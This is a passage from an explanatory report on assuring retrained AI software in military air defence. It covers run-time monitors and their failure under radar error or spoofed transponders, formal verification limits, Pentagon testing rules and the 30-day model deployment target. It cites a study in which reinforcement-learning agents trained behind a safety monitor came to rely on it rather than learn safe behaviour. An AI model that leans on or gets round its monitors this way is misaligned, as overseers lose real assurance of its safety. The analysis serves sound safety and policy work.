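The remedies described so far depend on people finding out what a new version does. A run-time monitor can limit the harm even if nobody has found this out. This separate, simpler program checks each output and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. Engineers verify the monitor thoroughly, and it keeps enforcing the same rule when they replace the learned system.

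Suppose a hypothetical air corridor is 10 km wide. The monitor accepts the learned ranking of a track only if the track lies more than 5 km from the centre line. Otherwise, it removes the track from the list for automatic engagement and sends it to an operator. As long as the monitor works and the launcher takes orders only through it, retraining cannot make the software fire automatically at a track reported inside the corridor. Testers therefore do not need to run another 299 trials for that one property after every release.

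The word "reported" matters, because the monitor uses the same track data as the learned system. The earlier radar that pointed one degree off shifted an aircraft 60 km away by about 1 km:

| Aircraft | True distance from centre line | Reported distance | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 4.5 km | 4.5 km | Sends the track to an operator |
| Airliner | 4.5 km | 5.5 km | Accepts the learned ranking |
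| Attacker | 5.5 km | 4.5 km | Sends the track to an operator, which costs time |
| Attacker using the corridor | 3 km | 3 km | Sends the track to an operator, which costs time |

The error in the second row takes away the airliner's protection and may also raise its learned threat score, because the aircraft appears to have left the corridor. The monitor is therefore likely to fail when the learned system is also more likely to be wrong.

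Engineers could add a margin of 1.5 km on each side to cover an error of 1 km, but this would also widen the protected airspace by 30%, which would help any attacker who used it. A margin does not help if the system has merged an airliner and an attacker into one track, or has assigned one aircraft's identity to another. The monitor could compare the aircraft's radar position with the one its transponder reports and alert the operator to any large difference. This adds a second source of evidence, but an enemy can transmit a false position and a broken transponder transmits nothing.

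Expected damage also depends on whether the monitor acts before or after the optimiser. In the earlier example with two weapons, suppose threat B is an airliner inside the corridor. If the monitor removes B before the optimiser runs, both weapons go to threat A and the expected damage is 0.6. If it blocks the shot at B only after the optimiser has assigned weapons, weapon 1 stays idle and the expected damage is 3.0.

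The monitor's own code needs checking too, because keeping the monitor separate would help little if a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction in force since September 8, 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which models and versions they used to write or test software.

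### Run-time monitors in flight

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind in its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. It contains no learned model, but it guards against the errors of human pilots, whose decisions, like those of a learned model, engineers cannot verify in advance.

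Learned flight control has had a shorter trial. The Air Force and DARPA tested learned programs on the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 one of the programs flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft kept the experimental software within safety limits. Pilots aboard could take over, but DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

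These flights show that engineers can change learned software quickly behind a layer of protection, but they provide little evidence of how reliable any one version was. Even if all 21 flights had gone without an intervention, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, and only if the software had stayed the same throughout.

A monitor can also change what the learned system learns. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained programs in simulation with different monitors switched on, and some came to depend on the monitor for safety. A threat evaluator trained behind the corridor monitor could have the same weakness. It would never be penalized for ranking an airliner in the corridor as dangerous, so training wouldn't correct that mistake.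 If a radar error then kept the monitor from protecting the airliner, the evaluator could rank it as a threat.

The flight examples apply only partly to threat evaluation. An aircraft about to hit the ground nearly always has a safe action, pulling up. An air defence system has no equivalent, because holding fire spares an airliner but lets an attacker through. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) accounts for this. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and rules out "never engaging targets" as the standard.

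The same directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits to end the engagement or ask the operator. Asking is a safeguard if the operator has four minutes, but not if only 15 seconds are left. The monitor could instead fall back on a rule-based priority list, which would be predictable but would bring back the weaknesses of fixed rules.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

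Formal verification with the methods described earlier becomes harder as a network grows. An invented network with one input, speed, shows why. The first of its two units outputs how far the speed is above 250 m/s, or 0 if the speed is lower. The second outputs how far the speed is below 250 m/s, or 0 if the speed is higher. The threat score is 0.02 times the sum of the two outputs.

Suppose engineers want to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5 at speeds from 200 to 300 m/s. Each unit can reach 50, so a quick estimate of the maximum is 0.02 × (50 + 50) = 2, which is above 1.5, and the proof fails. But the two units are never both above 0, so if the verifier treats speeds below and above 250 m/s as separate cases, it finds a maximum of 1 in each and the proof succeeds.

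Each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so practical tools have to rule out most of them without checking each one.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of 45 small networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The inputs were the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, much like the track data that a threat evaluator uses. For most of the networks, they proved that the system would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of the inputs. Some other proof attempts ran out of time, and some of the properties turned out to be false.

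Newer tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something narrower, such as that small changes to one input don't change the answer. Language models are far larger than these networks. Proofs also depend on exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding can produce wrong answers on inputs that a verifier has certified as safe.

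For a small threat evaluator, engineers could prove that a valid Mode 4 reply always keeps the score below the engagement threshold, but they cannot prove that the evaluator never ranks an airliner as hostile, because nobody can define "airliner" as a range of speeds, heights and headings that excludes every attacker. A proof no longer applies once developers retrain the network, but they can rerun it automatically. Rerunning it takes computing time but no missile firings, so the method suits networks that are updated often and are small enough to verify.

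### What the rules require after a change

If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, the Pentagon's directive requires officials to verify before fielding it that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. After the initial operational test, any further change must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to show that it has not weakened critical safety features.

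Some changes also require a new senior review, before development and again before fielding. A weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved and so put it outside the earlier approval. The directive gives no numerical threshold for "substantially". A program office could argue that monthly retraining changes only the parameters and not the algorithm, although twelve such updates might add up to a very different system. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

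The directive's more detailed triggers for extra testing fit conventional software better than neural networks. DOT&E, the operational test office, can order extra tests for each new "operating state", meaning a value of the variables that describe the system's status. Retraining a neural network can change which aircraft it ranks as hostile without adding an operating state such as "searching" or "engaging". The general duty to test changes would still apply, but much of it depends on directions from DOT&E, which has lost about half its staff.

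The Department of Defense's manual is more specific about learned systems. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train each model, including during testing, and which regression tests follow. They must also explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. After fielding, test organisations must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode and to detect shifts in the data promptly. These requirements match most of the remedies above, but the manual does not specify how much old evidence may count toward a new version.

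Researchers are still working on part of the problem. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which DOT&E sponsored, devotes one of its main parts to testing "weapon systems built to change over time".

Britain's JSP 936 also treats assurance as continuing work throughout a system's life, so approval at delivery is not enough for later versions.

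The Pentagon's counter-drone memo of September 2026 bans repeat safety reviews of systems with the same configuration unless a change creates new risks, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The announcement does not define "configuration". If retrained parameters count as a new configuration, the ban does not prevent another review. Otherwise, safety officials may first have to show that retraining has created a new risk, which is hard to do without testing.

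### How civil aviation treats learning in service

Civil aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Neither document gives manufacturers an established way to certify an aircraft system that changes its own parameters in flight.

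Airlines can wait to change their software because no enemy is adapting its tactics to defeat an autopilot. An air defence unit that froze its software for years might be easy to defeat, even if the software was safe to test. The aviation approach of freezing the software, analysing the effects of each change and approving the new version can still work in air defence if the cycle takes weeks. It cannot accommodate a system that changes between engagements.

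### New models within 30 days

By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for updates to go out "faster than the enemy can adapt" (Department of War, 2026). In January 2026, the department told its chief digital and AI office to agree a schedule with vendors so that forces can have the newest models "deployed within 30 days of public release". Officials must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models. The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must remove blockers.

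Kane and Chaudhry describe the target as a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) stays closer to the memo's wording, which requires a schedule that makes deployment within that time possible. On that reading, nobody has to put every new model into every system. But one of the strategy's priority projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the target could apply to software that helps choose what to attack.

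The testing rules are weakest for these models, since the manual excludes generative AI and the directive appears not to cover planning tools. Kane and Chaudhry argue that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete because models do many tasks and change constantly. They report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each vendor released a new model every three months, there would be 32 releases a year. Testing every release from scratch to the 1% standard would take 9,568 failure-free trials a year for a single task.

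The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their procurement processes so they can adopt the most advanced models quickly. By the same date, defence and intelligence officials had to submit standard test methods, including methods for keeping high-security AI systems verified while in use. The memorandum also calls for planning an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

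Supporters of the 30-day target can argue, as with counter-drone systems, that delay has a downside because a newer model may correct an old one's faults. But the newer model may also make new errors in military cases that a public benchmark does not contain, so its benchmark results may show only the improvement.

Thirty days could be enough for a limited release. Staff could immediately use the new model for summaries and other work they can easily check. For targeting and air defence, the older model could stay in use while testers ran the new one on the same cases, without acting on its output, and examined where the two models' outputs differed. That would meet the target only if "deployed" can mean available on the network rather than in use for every task. The strategy does not define the word, but it measures progress by the speed of deployment and the use of AI, so program managers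 have an incentive to choose the broader meaning.
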